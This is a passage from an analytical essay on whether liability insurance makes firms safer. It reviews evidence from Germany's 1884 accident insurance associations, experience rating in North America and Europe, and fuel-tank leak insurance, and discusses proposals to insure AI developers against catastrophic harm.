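Talesh (2015), in *Legal Intermediaries*, studied this in insurance that covers employers when workers sue them for discrimination, harassment or wrongful dismissal. Insurers introduced it in the early 1990s, and more than 55 companies were selling it two decades later. Industry officials resisted formal interviews, so Talesh attended four of their conferences over two years, spoke to 29 people there for five to thirty minutes each, and analysed four webinars along with insurers' policies, industry guides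 and loss-prevention manuals.

Talesh concluded that insurers play up the threat of lawsuits and then sell employers help managing it, mostly by encouraging them to adopt written policies and procedures. He thought this may sometimes make workplaces fairer and at other times simply make claims "more defensible". He had no data on whether the insurance led employers to discriminate more or less, so the study is evidence only about the advice they receive. A written complaints procedure, for example, could protect workers as well as help the employer in court.

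Some harm never leads to a successful claim. Trout mentions the decline of American newsrooms. Social media algorithms were one of many causes, so it would be hard to say who should sue whom. Other claims come too late for higher premiums to prevent the harm. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the largest lawsuits came decades later, when the responsible firm might no longer exist.

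Trout's main remedy for legal manoeuvring is strict liability, under which a developer gains much less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Lawyers could still argue about whether the developer's model caused the harm and how much compensation was due. In Trout's favourite example, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But factories changed in many other ways over those two decades, so the figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall was due to insurers.

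Strict liability can also raise prices, because customers end up paying for a company's insurance against injuries that many victims' health insurance or other policies already cover. Mark Geistfeld makes this point in the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which appears on LexBlog. He argues that people could end up worse off even if strict liability made AI safer, because the extra insurance might cost more than the added safety is worth. This is a serious objection to strict liability for every faulty product, but it has less force against Trout's proposal, which is mainly about rare catastrophes, where a victim's own insurance may not go far.

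Strict liability for AI catastrophes would require legislators or courts to change the law. Disclosure rules are easier to pass and would also help, because companies and insurers can't hide what they have to publish. Trout reports that laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches led cyber insurers and their customers to focus on reducing harm again.

### Insurance without liability

In the Institute for Law & AI's comments on California's draft report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), the legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold object for a different reason. They like the idea of using insurance to make AI safer, but they argue that a developer has no reason to buy liability insurance if it doesn't expect to pay for harm to outsiders.

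Making insurance compulsory does not solve this problem. If liability law has gaps, courts rarely enforce it or Congress overrides it, the insurer expects to pay little, and a dangerous developer gets a cheap policy. Weil and Arnold also warn against safe harbours, which would protect developers from lawsuits in return for steps such as publishing safety information. A developer with that protection would have much less reason to take precautions that the law didn't specifically require.

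Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes companies pay for the damage their emissions cause. Scientists have understood climate change for decades, but that knowledge alone did not persuade companies to burn less fuel. Liability would similarly make companies pay for the damage their AI causes. Weil and Arnold say a tax on AI risk would not work because nobody can measure the risk in advance.

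If officials can't estimate the risk well enough to tax it, insurers may not be able to estimate it well enough to charge a fair premium. Weil and Arnold accept that the difficulty of modelling some AI risks may limit what insurance can do. Liability doesn't require such an estimate, because courts decide after the harm has happened. But the prospect of a judgment gives a developer little incentive to prevent harm if it cannot pay or never expects the harm.

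In a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil says that liability alone won't solve public good problems, including AI safety research. An insurer that covered several developers could do better on these problems. In Noema, Weil proposes punitive damages for harms too large for any insurance policy.

Germany makes insurers pay for workplace accidents without a court first holding the employer liable. A law could likewise require AI insurers to pay victims directly and charge developers for the cover. Weil and Arnold are right that somebody must have a duty to pay, but a lawsuit against the developer is only one way to create that duty.

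Legislators have so far mostly moved away from creating such a duty. California's S.B. 53 caps its fines at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Tech Policy Press reported in 2025 that the European Parliament had declined to challenge that decision.

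## Did Germany's accident insurance associations reduce accidents?

In 1884, German legislators made the employers in each industry pay jointly for workers injured in workplace accidents, whoever was at fault. They let the associations that collected the money write and enforce safety rules.

In *Incentives that Saved Lives*, the economic historians Guinnane and Streb (2012) reconstructed the insurance system's first thirty years from the reports and archives of the government office that supervised the associations. They concluded that the associations compensated injured workers well but were slow to make factories safer. In 1914 there were 9.7 accidents per thousand insured workers, more than double the rate when the system began. Deaths and serious injuries did fall, and Guinnane and Streb estimate that they would have fallen sooner if the associations had used their existing powers more.

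### What the 1884 law set up

Under an earlier law from 1871, most injured workers got compensation only if they could prove the owner was at fault. Few could afford to sue, and those who settled usually got little. Many employers bought liability insurance, and contemporaries complained that the insurers were expert at delaying payment. Employers disliked the law too, because they thought judges awarded too much. The head of a Bochum steel company remarked that workers who won their cases lived on pensions, while those who lost had to beg.

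The 1884 law compensated injured workers regardless of fault. A permanently disabled worker got free medical care and a pension of two-thirds of earnings. A widow got 20 percent of her husband's earnings, and each child 15 percent until the age of 15. In exchange, workers gave up the right to sue their employers. Awards became smaller but more certain. One association spent about 182 marks per accident in 1886, while a private insurer had paid more than 500 marks per accident in 1882.

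Every employer in the industries the law covered had to join an association, and employers paid all the contributions. Workers' health insurance paid the medical costs for the first thirteen weeks, so the associations had less reason to worry about injuries that healed quickly. The system covered almost 3 million workers in 1885 and 9.2 million in 1914, when there were 68 associations. Makers of musical instruments had one for the whole country, and the iron and steel industry had eight regional ones.

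The associations could write safety rules for their members, send inspectors and fine firms that broke the rules. Member firms governed the associations, and larger firms had more votes. A firm with 20 workers had one vote, a firm with 1,000 had 18 and a firm with 10,000 had 108, so a few large firms could outvote many small ones. The Imperial Insurance Office, a national regulator, oversaw the associations and had to approve each one's scale of charges.

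### How the associations divided the bill

An association added up what it had spent in a year and split the total among its members. It gave each type of workplace a risk figure, which was supposed to reflect how much accidents there usually cost. A firm's contribution units were its wage bill multiplied by its risk figure, and its share of the bill was its share of everyone's units:

C = E × (W × G) ÷ (sum of W × G over all members)

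C is the firm's contribution, E the association's spending, W the firm's wage bill and G its risk figure. Suppose the members' units add up to 1,000 and one firm has 100 of them. If the association spends 50,000 marks, that firm pays 5,000 marks, whether its workers had ten accidents that year or none.

The risk figures came from past accidents across all workplaces of the same type. For example, between 1885 and 1893 the textile association's wool-spinning mills had 72 deaths, 12 cases of permanent total disability, 652 of permanent partial disability and 109 of temporary disability. The association counted 10 points for a death, 30 for a total disability, 15 for a partial disability and 1 for a temporary disability. That came to 10,969 points for 209,257 full-time workers, or about 52 points per thousand workers. A death scored a third as much as a total disability because the points measured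 what an accident cost the association, and a widow's pension was cheaper than a disabled worker's.

Unlike the temp agency's surcharge in the warehouse case, which depended on the agency's own claims, the early associations' rates depended on the claims of everyone in the same line of work. Firms found this hard to accept. In 1893, eight years after the system started, one engineering association was still explaining to its members why a firm without accidents had to pay the same rate as the rest.

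### Why a safer factory saved so little

If the firm with a tenth of the units prevents an accident that would have cost the association 1,000 marks, it saves 100 marks and the other members save 900. The firm will therefore pass up many precautions that are worth taking.

Guinnane and Streb put this into a simple model. A firm can cut its expected accident costs by *e* marks per worker, and doing so costs it *v(e)* marks. Each further mark of reduction costs more than the one before, so the marginal cost, *v′(e)*, keeps rising. How far the firm goes depends on how it pays for accidents:

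- If it bears all its own losses, its cost per worker is *g − e + v(e)*, where *g* is the expected cost of accidents when it makes no effort. One more mark of reduction saves it one mark, so it continues until *v′(e)* = 1.
- If it pays the average of *n* similar firms, one more mark of reduction lowers that average by only 1/*n*. It stops when *v′(e)* = 1/*n*.
- If it pays a fixed rate that its own record can't change, it saves nothing and invests nothing.

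Suppose that *v(e)* = *e*²/20, so the marginal cost is *e*/10. A firm that bears its own losses then spends 5 marks per worker to cut accident costs by 10 marks per worker. If it shares its losses with 99 others, it cuts accident costs by only a tenth of a mark per worker.

This problem arises in large groups. If five AI developers of equal size pooled their losses in the same way, each would still bear a fifth of its own losses and, in this example, would cut accident costs by 2 marks. That is far more than in a German association, but still much less than 10 marks.

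The model probably exaggerates how much the 1884 law weakened incentives. Its baseline is a firm that pays for every accident, but under the 1871 law only railways had strict liability, and most injured workers elsewhere got little or nothing. On the other hand, private insurers before 1884 often based premiums on each firm's own accident record, a practice the associations dropped.

Averaging contributions across firms also made workers cheaper to employ in unusually dangerous firms and more expensive in safe ones, so in theory it shifted jobs towards more dangerous work. A firm could lower its contribution most quickly by cutting its wage bill, perhaps by replacing workers with machines.

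Each scale of charges lasted three to five years, so safer factories had to wait for the next scale to pay less. The Imperial Insurance Office made this problem worse from 1896 by requiring associations to calculate risk figures from all their accidents since the system began. In the iron and steel associations, the rate of serious non-fatal accidents was 5.8 per thousand workers before 1909 and 4.7 in 1910, but the old accidents still counted when the associations set new charges. The office justified the rule by the law of large numbers. Guinnane and Streb think it was a statistical mistake, since old accidents are a poor guide to the danger of new machines, and some of the associations made the same complaint at the time.

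### The regulator against the boards

The 1884 law allowed associations to raise or lower an individual firm's rate, which would have solved much of the free-rider problem, but few did so. In 1914, the board of the northwestern iron and steel association said it didn't want the power to grant discounts because it would receive many applications and only create dissatisfaction. The association rarely used surcharges either.

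The associations also put very different workplaces into the same risk class. In the 1880s they had an average of 6.6 risk classes each. In 1897 the smelting and rolling mill association of Rhineland-Westphalia gave non-iron smelters and gun drillers the same risk figure, 35. Its records implied figures of 25 for the smelters and 56 for the gun drillers, so the gun drillers paid the same rate despite costing more than twice as much.

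For the scale that began in 1900, the Imperial Insurance Office asked this association for 26 classes instead of six. The board admitted that more classes would match the accident record better, but refused. When the office suggested 13, the board refused again and accused the office of illegally interfering with the association's right to govern itself. The association adopted seven. It did not move to 33 until 1910, and it then defended the change with the office's own arguments. By 1915 the southern German iron and steel association had 69.

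More classes meant fewer firms in each, so each firm had a larger effect on its own future rate, but the effect was still small. In 1914 the eight iron and steel associations averaged about 6,000 establishments each. If an association of that size divided its members evenly into six classes, each class would have about 1,000 establishments. With 33 classes, each would have about 180, and an establishment would bear roughly half a percent of the cost of its own accidents. Large firms bore more. If the extra classes did make factories safer, it was probably also because they made dangerous kinds of work more expensive, which gave firms a reason to do less of it.

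Associations sometimes used rates against members they didn't like. In 1909 the southwestern iron association proposed a risk figure of 23 for its steam roller operators, who were a poor fit for the association. The operators asked for 8.5, but the other members voted them down. After the operators appealed, the regulator got the figure reduced to 16, close to the 15.04 that their own accidents implied. Another association, for precious and base metals, tried to keep out a company that filled cartridges with gunpowder. Guinnane and Streb point out that an insurer able to price every risk correctly wouldn't mind who joined.

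Because the price of accidents was wrong, the regulator turned increasingly to rules. In June 1890 it told the associations that transmission belts and gears caused almost a quarter of all serious machine accidents. In 731 cases the worker had been caught in gears, most of which had no cover, so covering them was a cheap and obvious remedy. The regulator could also compare associations and pass on methods that worked, so production managers did not have to look for them.

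Firms often ignored the rules, and the fines were low. The average association collected almost 6,000 marks in fines in 1913, or about 51 marks for every million marks its members paid in wages. But spending on writing and enforcing rules, most of it on inspectors' salaries, nearly doubled as a share of contributions between 1900 and 1914, while income from fines fell slightly. Guinnane and Streb think fines may have fallen because firms expected to get caught and behaved better, although inspectors may also have become more lenient.

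They also think the associations and the regulator had different aims. The associations only had to pay capped benefits, so to them an accident cost no more than the pension. The regulator wanted them to prevent more accidents than that cost alone would justify. So a single mutual with no competitors, the arrangement Trout favours for AI developers, spent years resisting the official who wanted it to reward safety.

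### What happened to accidents

The total accident rate rose until 1907 because of an increase in minor accidents, and then began to decline. Serious non-fatal accidents fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914. The death rate across all the associations fell by only about 0.1 per thousand workers over the whole period. In construction, the total accident rate was 18.1 per thousand workers in 1914, with about 1.5 deaths per thousand.

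Guinnane and Streb don't trust the figures for minor accidents because firms might not have reported them all. A worker bruised by a heavy object might shrug it off, or the foreman might give him the rest of the day off. Deaths are hard to hide, and the figures for serious accidents are probably sound as well, because employers had to report all accidents to the police and workers could go to arbitration if they thought the firm had understated an injury.

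Some of the extra minor accidents may be a good sign, because a guard or a faster rescue can turn a serious injury into a minor one. Guinnane and Streb followed associations over time and found that when serious accidents fell by 10 percent, minor ones rose by about 4.5 percent. To check whether the national figures reflected the growth of dangerous industries such as steel, they recalculated the accident rate as if each association had kept its 1886 share of the workforce, and got almost the same result.

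None of this shows that the associations caused the fall in serious accidents. The law covered factories from the start, and later laws added other trades such as construction, so there is no comparable group of German factories outside the system. Better machines and medicine could have reduced deaths anyway.

### Did rates and rules make the difference?

Guinnane and Streb therefore compared the associations with one another, testing whether an association's accident rate fell when it used its tools more than before. The tools they measured were the number of risk classes, the ratio between the highest and lowest risk figure, and spending on enforcement. Their data cover 68 associations from 1885 to 1914, but include risk classes for only 49. They controlled for lasting differences between associations, changes that affected all of them in a given year, and each association's size and average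 wages.

In this first analysis, associations that spent more on enforcement had fewer deaths and fewer serious accidents. The number of risk classes and the spread of rates made no detectable difference.

A simple comparison like this can understate how useful the tools are, because an association might hire inspectors or revise its rates precisely when accidents are getting worse. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects how much an association uses a tool but has no other connection with accidents. Guinnane and Streb used the number of past accidents for which the association was still paying claims, reasoning that a heavy burden of old claims pushes a board to act. They added a second variable, which is the number of workers insured in the previous period according to the text, but past fines according to the appendix.

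With this method, risk classes and enforcement both seemed to reduce deaths and serious accidents. A 10 percent increase in the number of risk classes cut deaths by 7.9 percent and serious accidents by 12.2 percent. A 10 percent increase in enforcement spending cut deaths by 1.5 percent and serious accidents by 1.8 percent. The spread of rates still had no clear effect, and none of the three tools reduced the total number of accidents, because minor ones increased.

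The result for risk classes is shaky because it appears only with the second method, and Guinnane and Streb acknowledge that their variables are probably weak predictors of how many classes an association had. The average number of classes nearly quadrupled between 1885 and 1914, which at the estimated rates would have cut deaths by about two-thirds and serious accidents by about four-fifths. Actual deaths fell much less. Guinnane and Streb warn against extrapolating this far, and something else may have been pushing accidents up, but the estimated effect may also be too large.

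The enforcement result is firmer, since it appears with both methods and the predictors are strong. It still depends on old claims having no other link to new accidents. A trade that is steadily becoming more dangerous would violate this condition, because it will have both more old claims and more new accidents. Guinnane and Streb say the condition holds automatically because the claims are from an earlier period, but the earlier date doesn't rule out such a trend.

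*Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb 2015), the version published in the Journal of Economic History, still concludes that consistent use of rules and rates would have reduced accidents earlier and further. This conclusion compares associations that did more with associations that did less, so it doesn't establish what Trout calls a net regulatory effect. That would need a comparison with German factories that had no insurance.

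### The associations now

Mergers have reduced the 68 associations of 1914 to nine for commercial employers, alongside separate insurers for the public sector. The associations now cover occupational diseases as well as accidents. Germany has what DGUV calls a dual system, in which state authorities enforce government safety laws and the associations enforce their own rules. The government also influences those rules. In July 2026 it wanted to make the duty to test electrical equipment more practical, and DGUV accepted that aim in *Pflicht zur Prüfung elektrischer Anlagen wird überarbeitet* on condition that the level of protection stayed the same.

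The insurers have few inspectors for the number of firms they cover. According to DGUV's statistics handbook for 2024 (2026), 2,375 inspectors visited 234,295 firms and institutions that year, about 7 percent of the firms insured. About half of the visits were to construction firms. The construction association visited 18 percent of its members, while the association for offices and administration visited 1 percent. According to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2024), the construction association doesn't have enough staff to help every member, and since 2023 it has used an AI tool to pick the 20,000 firms a year that most need advice. The insurers spent €1.5 billion on prevention in 2024, equal to 12 percent of their spending on compensation, up from about 7.5 percent in 1995.

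Reportable workplace accidents in Germany, meaning those that kill someone or keep them off work for more than three days, fell from 46.6 per thousand full-time workers in 1995 to 17.3 in 2024. *Sicherheit und Gesundheit als Resilienzfaktor* (Pappelbaum, 2026) gives provisional figures for 2025 of 730,598 accidents and 335 deaths, both slightly lower than in 2024.

The overall rate flatters the recent trend, however. The handbook's count of full-time workers in the public sector doubled from 5.0 million in 2015 to 9.9 million in 2024, while their accidents hardly changed, so the rate there halved. Among the commercial associations, where the number of workers stayed about the same, the rate fell from 23.0 to 20.2. (An earlier announcement in ASU gave a national rate of 20.6 for 2024, because it counted far fewer workers.)

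None of these rates is comparable with the 9.7 per thousand of 1914, which used a different definition of an accident. Deaths are easier to compare. Construction had about 150 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1914 and fewer than 4 in 2024. The 2024 figure leaves out people who die more than 30 days after the accident, but that can't explain a fortyfold difference.

The associations claim much of the credit for the continuous decline in accidents. DGUV's *Prevention guidelines for German social accident insurance institutions* attributes it mainly to prevention. Schmeisser (1997), writing for the associations' federation, estimated that contributions would have been about double if serious accidents had stayed as frequent as in 1960. The estimate reflects the savings from fewer accidents but doesn't show who brought about the decline.

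Commuting accidents offer a rough check. The associations pay for them too, but their inspectors visit workplaces, not roads. These are the handbook's totals:

| | 1995 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable accidents at work | 1,651,481 | 754,660 | −54% |
| Reportable commuting accidents | 264,584 | 173,483 | −34% |
| Deaths at work | 1,326 | 345 | −74% |
| Deaths while commuting | 911 | 215 | −76% |

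Deaths fell as fast on the way to work, where the associations have little control, as they did at work. Safer cars probably explain much of the fall on the roads but not the fall in factories, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, the table shows that deaths can fall by three-quarters without workplace inspectors. Non-fatal accidents fell faster at work than on the way there, which prevention, a shift from factory to office jobs, or both could explain. In 2026 the news agency dpa reported fewer accidents at work and more on the way there (*Mehr Unfälle bei Weg zu Schule und Arbeit*).

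### Germany, Belgium and Britain

Another way to look for an effect is to compare Germany with countries where separate bodies handle accident insurance and safety regulation. *Compensation for industrial accidents and incentives for prevention* (Philipsen, 2009) compares Germany with Belgium and Britain.

Belgium also requires employers to insure workers regardless of fault, but employers there buy cover from private insurers, of which there were 17. In Britain, employers must carry liability insurance, which pays only if the employer was at fault, and a state benefit helps injured workers who can't or don't sue. A separate government agency, the Health and Safety Executive, enforces safety rules.

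Accidents fell in all three countries, and Philipsen thought the fall was clearest in Germany. By his figures, deaths at work fell 48 percent in Germany and 20 percent in Belgium between 1994 and 2004. In Britain, deaths of private-sector employees fell 10 percent between 1994/95 and 2004/05. Such small numbers vary a lot from year to year, and if the British decade starts and ends a year earlier, the fall is 31 percent. Accident rates per hour worked fell by similar amounts in Germany and Belgium between 2000 and 2004, by 27 and 24 percent.

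Germany also reported a higher rate of workplace deaths than Britain. Britain recorded about 0.6 deaths per 100,000 employees in 2005/06, while DGUV's figure for 2005 is about 1.9 per 100,000 full-time workers. Part of the gap could come from differences in what countries count, such as whether they include road accidents.

Philipsen concluded that it was impossible to say how much the compensation systems had affected safety, and gave several reasons:

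- Three countries with different systems had the same trend, which might mean that the system has little influence.
- Belgium counted accidents that cost a single day of work, while Germany and Britain counted only those that cost more than three.
- Rules also changed within countries. When Britain revised its reporting rules in 1996, recorded major injuries among private-sector employees jumped from 16,568 to 27,964 in a year.
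- Heavy industry declined, and people became less willing to accept danger at work.

Changes in German law create a similar problem. Philipsen's table shows new accident pensions falling from 33,966 in 1996 to 28,135 in 1997. But according to DGUV, from 1997 a worker had to be disabled for 26 weeks instead of 13 to qualify for a pension. At least part of the fall therefore had nothing to do with safety.

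Philipsen was more confident about the German system's finances. Average contributions fell from 1.51 percent of wages in 1960 to 1.35 percent in 2003. Philipsen took this as a sign that the system's incentives were working fairly well, but closing coal mines and steelworks would also have lowered contributions, even if no remaining workplace had become safer.

The comparison is more useful on how the three countries priced risk. Since the 1960s and 1970s, German contributions have depended partly on each firm's own accidents, so the individual rates that most boards refused before 1914 have become normal. In Belgium, private insurers were free to charge by individual risk, but the government still proposed more experience rating in 2006. It also proposed charging firms between €3,000 and €15,000 if they had more accidents than their sector's average for two or three years running. In Britain,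 small firms told a government review in 2003 that insurers charged them a standard rate and ignored their good safety records. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this kind of pricing from AI insurers, and commercial insurers used it even for workplace accidents, which are frequent and well documented.

Philipsen suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that making one organisation responsible for both insurance and safety regulation may reduce accidents. The closest German evidence to a test of a single tool comes from the bonus schemes that associations in the sugar and butchery trades introduced for individual firms.

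## Do risk-based premiums make insured firms safer?

In 1966, the sugar association began adjusting each firm's contribution to reflect its accident record, with unusually large surcharges and rebates. Kötz and Schäfer (1993) tested the effect using regression analysis in *Economic incentives to accident prevention*. According to Philipsen and Faure's survey of this literature, *The Role of Private Insurance in Governing Work-Related Risks*, Kötz and Schäfer found that accidents fell considerably after the change and credited the financial incentive it gave managers. The study's main weakness is that it covers one industry that changed its rules once, so new machinery or different reporting habits could explain part of the fall.

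The butchery association rewarded precautions instead of good accident records. From 2002 it published a yearly list of safety measures that went beyond the legal minimum, and firms that adopted them earned points worth up to 5 percent off their contributions. About 8,000 companies (46 percent) took part. Reportable accidents fell by 28 percent in six years, compared with 16 percent in the sector in general. The scheme is the first case study in *Economic incentives to improve occupational safety and health* (2010), a review by the European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA.

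Van den Broek and Krüger report in *Cost-Benefit-Analysis of Economic Incentives at National Level* that in 2007 participants had 4.6 fewer accidents per thousand full-time workers than non-participants, and firms that had taken part for all six years had 12 fewer. They calculate that the scheme may have prevented 783 accidents that year, assuming that participants would otherwise have had as many accidents as non-participants. That assumption is doubtful because careful firms are more likely to sign up. Krüger also worked for the association.

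Their own figures also suggest this. A line fitted to the data implies about 88 accidents per thousand workers where the rebate was 2 percent and about 38 where it was 3 percent. An extra 1 percent off the bill is unlikely to have more than halved accidents, especially since they cite research suggesting that a rebate typically has to reach 25 percent to interest firms. More likely, safer firms collected more points. According to OSHwiki, EU-OSHA's online encyclopedia, some firms take a bonus for things they would have done anyway. When evaluators asked firms about a Dutch tax break for safer equipment, 83 percent said they would have invested without it.

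### American workplaces

American workers' compensation insurers adjust a firm's premium for its past claims, a practice called experience rating. Their formula mixes the firm's own claims with its industry's average, and the larger the firm, the more its own claims count. A firm with ten workers may go years without an injury by luck, while one with ten thousand has enough injuries each year for its record to reflect its risk. Many researchers had no data on individual premiums, so they used firm size as a stand-in for the degree of experience rating. John Ruser compared 41 states between 1972 and 1979 and attributed the lower injury rates of large firms to experience rating.

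Large firms may be safer for other reasons, however. Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006) point out in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* that safety may cost less per worker in a large firm, which can spread the cost of a safety department over more people.

Chelius and Smith (1983) found that experience rating had no measurable effect on safety. But Philipsen reports that they admitted their measure of how much an extra claim added to a firm's premium was rather crude, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They got a similar result ten years later in Washington State, where small firms could earn a discount by having no injuries that led to lost working time. This may be because small firms didn't know about the discount or couldn't follow the calculation.

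Small firms may also have too little at stake. Russell (1974), in *Safety Incentives in Workmen's Compensation Insurance*, found that the most common American formula gave them negligible incentives. Neuhauser (2012), however, calculated that a single $10,000 claim raised a small employer's premium by about 16 percent if the employer was experience-rated and by about 0.5 percent if it was not. He estimated that extending experience rating to more small employers would cut their injuries and costs by 8 to 16 percent.

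The most favourable American results concern deaths, which are hard for employers to hide. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. Their results suggest that higher premiums improve safety more than moral hazard harms it, and they estimated that death rates would be over 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. In a 1990 study, they estimated that death rates would be more than 40 percent higher, or about 2,000 more deaths a year, if workers could not sue either. Other researchers have credited federal safety regulation with a reduction of only 2 to 4 percent.

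These figures extrapolate a long way from the data, because nobody has observed a modern United States without workers' compensation. They also compare the existing system with one in which employers owe injured workers little or nothing, so they don't measure a net regulatory effect. The two studies are better evidence for making employers pay than for involving insurers.

### Canada's natural experiments

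Some Canadian provinces switched from flat rates to experience rating, which lets researchers compare the same industries before and after. Bruce and Atkins (1993) found that when Ontario switched, death rates fell by 40 percent in forestry and 20 percent in construction. But they had only industry-wide figures for those two industries, so they couldn't check whether the firms with the most to gain had improved the most.

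Campolieti and colleagues had records for individual firms. They followed 4,293 firms in British Columbia from 1983 to 1992, none of which had been experience-rated before the province introduced its scheme. For most firms, the provincial board calculated the rate as

R = B × (1 + E)

Each firm's premium started from its industry's base rate. If the firm's claims costs, relative to its payroll, were above or below the industry's, its rate rose or fell by the same percentage, up to a limit of 33 percent either way. A firm with a base rate of $3 per $100 of payroll could therefore pay from $2 to $4.

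After the change, firms had fewer claims for short absences and fewer claims for medical care alone. Campolieti and colleagues report no similar fall in permanent disabilities or deaths, although deaths may have been too rare for them to detect one. All but 412 of the firms joined in 1987, so anything else that changed then could have affected the result. The researchers also could not tell whether firms had prevented injuries or only reduced claims.

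### How long a precaution takes to pay for itself

Suppose a firm with average claims pays $3 per $100 on a payroll of $2 million, or $60,000 a year. It spends $40,000 on machine guards that permanently cut its claims costs by 20 percent. If each year's rate reflects the two previous years' claims, the firm saves nothing in the first year. In the second year, half of the claims used to set the rate date from after the guards went in, so it saves $6,000. From the third year it saves $12,000 a year, and by the end of the fifth it has saved $42,000, more than the guards cost. The real scheme was probably slower, because the board counted costs up to the middle of the following year before setting a rate.

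If the same firm has an accident that costs $10 million, the 33 percent limit means that it pays about $20,000 a year more for the two years in which the accident counts, or $40,000 altogether. It would pay the same for any accident large enough to reach the limit. A pension that the board awards more than 30 months after the start of the period doesn't count. Such a limit protects small firms from ruinous bills, but it leaves them with almost no extra reason to prevent the worst accidents.

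### Fewer claims from the same number of injuries

The machine guards saved the firm money by reducing its claims, but the firm would have saved just as much by talking injured workers out of filing them. Ruser (2008), in John Burton's *Workers' Compensation Policy Review*, warns that reported injuries can change even when safety doesn't, for instance because employers keep injured people at work to avoid higher premiums.

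Firms can cut claims costs without preventing accidents by contesting claims, pressuring workers not to file, or avoiding hires whose age or health makes a claim more likely. Other methods are harmless or even useful, such as giving an injured worker lighter duties so that she can return sooner. Kralj (1994) surveyed 500 Ontario employers and found that experience rating led them both to prevent accidents and to manage claims. He thought managing claims was at least as important, and possibly cheaper for the firms.

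Later work in Ontario was less encouraging. Tompa and colleagues (2012) studied every firm in the province's programme from 1998 to 2007 and found no significant link between how strongly a firm was experience-rated and how many injuries it declared. They found signs, however, that firms were getting workers back to their jobs faster and managing costs. MacEachen and colleagues (2006) found that some employers hired temporary agency workers for dangerous jobs, so that the injuries went on the record of the agency, which usually can't make the customer's workplace safer.

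Lengagne's French study avoids part of this problem by looking at working conditions as well as injuries. Using 2005 data on industry and construction, she found that experience rating was associated with less tiring work, less exposure to dust and smoke, and fewer injuries. Firms improved safety when premiums rose but didn't cut back when premiums fell. However, the data were sector averages for a single year, so she couldn't compare individual firms before and after their premiums changed.

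In 2003 and 2004, the Netherlands ended experience rating, which bases premiums on a firm's past claims, for small firms' disability insurance. De Groot and Koning (2016) found that 7 percent more of these firms' workers went onto disability benefits as a result. This is good evidence that premiums change what employers do, although disability benefits also cover illnesses unrelated to work. In Finland, Kyyrä and Tuomala (2013) found no such effect when the authorities extended experience rating to more firms, and suggested that employers may not have understood how their premiums were calculated.

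*Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007), led from Canada's Institute for Work & Health, found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries and strong evidence that actual fines and citations do. A later review from the same institute found that inspections reduce injuries when they end in penalties, according to AWCBC, the association of Canada's workers' compensation boards. Guinnane and Streb similarly found that fewer deaths in the early German associations were more firmly linked to enforcement spending than to the design of the rates. Unlike those associations, a commercial AI insurer would have no power to fine anyone.

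### Leaking fuel tanks

The best evidence for risk-based premiums comes from petrol stations. In 1988 the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered everyone for a small flat fee, typically about $100 per tank per year, and taxed fuel to pay for the rest. An owner with an old steel tank paid the same fee as one with a new fibreglass tank. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. The other two states kept their funds.

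Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks:

| | Sites with a leak per 100, yearly average 1990–94 | Same, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules forced owners to replace or upgrade old tanks by 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that the difference amounted to about 3,200 leaks prevented over eight years and about $400 million saved in cleanup costs. They also checked whether more stations had closed in Michigan, and found that the share closing was almost the same in both states.

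Hiding a leak is also difficult. Owners who fail to report one face penalties of $11,000 a day, regulators check the ground when a tank is removed, and buyers normally test a site before paying for it. Claims suppression is therefore a less likely explanation here than it is for workplace injuries.

The size of the effect is less certain, because only one state made the switch and it had the most leaks to begin with. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 per 100 sites instead of 2.56. On that assumption, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, not 3,200. Both figures compare private insurance with a state fund that charged everyone the same, so they don't show whether insured owners were more careful than uninsured owners would have been.

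How the insurers set their prices also matters. One large insurer based its premiums much more on a tank's age and construction than on the owner's claims. It charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for the oldest single-walled ones. After a leak, it raised the premium by only 10 to 20 percent, or at most $370 a year, while an average cleanup cost $125,000. Insurers could price this way because engineers knew why tanks leak.

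Even then, the savings came slowly. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one. At the midpoints of the insurer's price ranges, it saved the owner about $110 a year at first and more than $1,000 a year after 25 years. The savings would cover a $2,800 difference in the sixteenth year, or in the twenty-first if the owner could have earned 5 percent interest on the money. That is still a good investment for a tank that lasts 30 years. An AI developer that paid extra for a safeguard on one model would need to recover the money much sooner, because it might replace the model within a year.

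### Pollution insurance in China

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, found that environmental liability insurance in China led firms to put less effort into treating water pollution. Different places introduced the insurance at different times, so they could compare firms before and after its introduction with firms in places that had not yet adopted it. The effect was smaller in regions with strict supervision. The researchers measured pollution treatment, and less treatment doesn't necessarily mean more of the sudden accidents that liability insurers worry about most.

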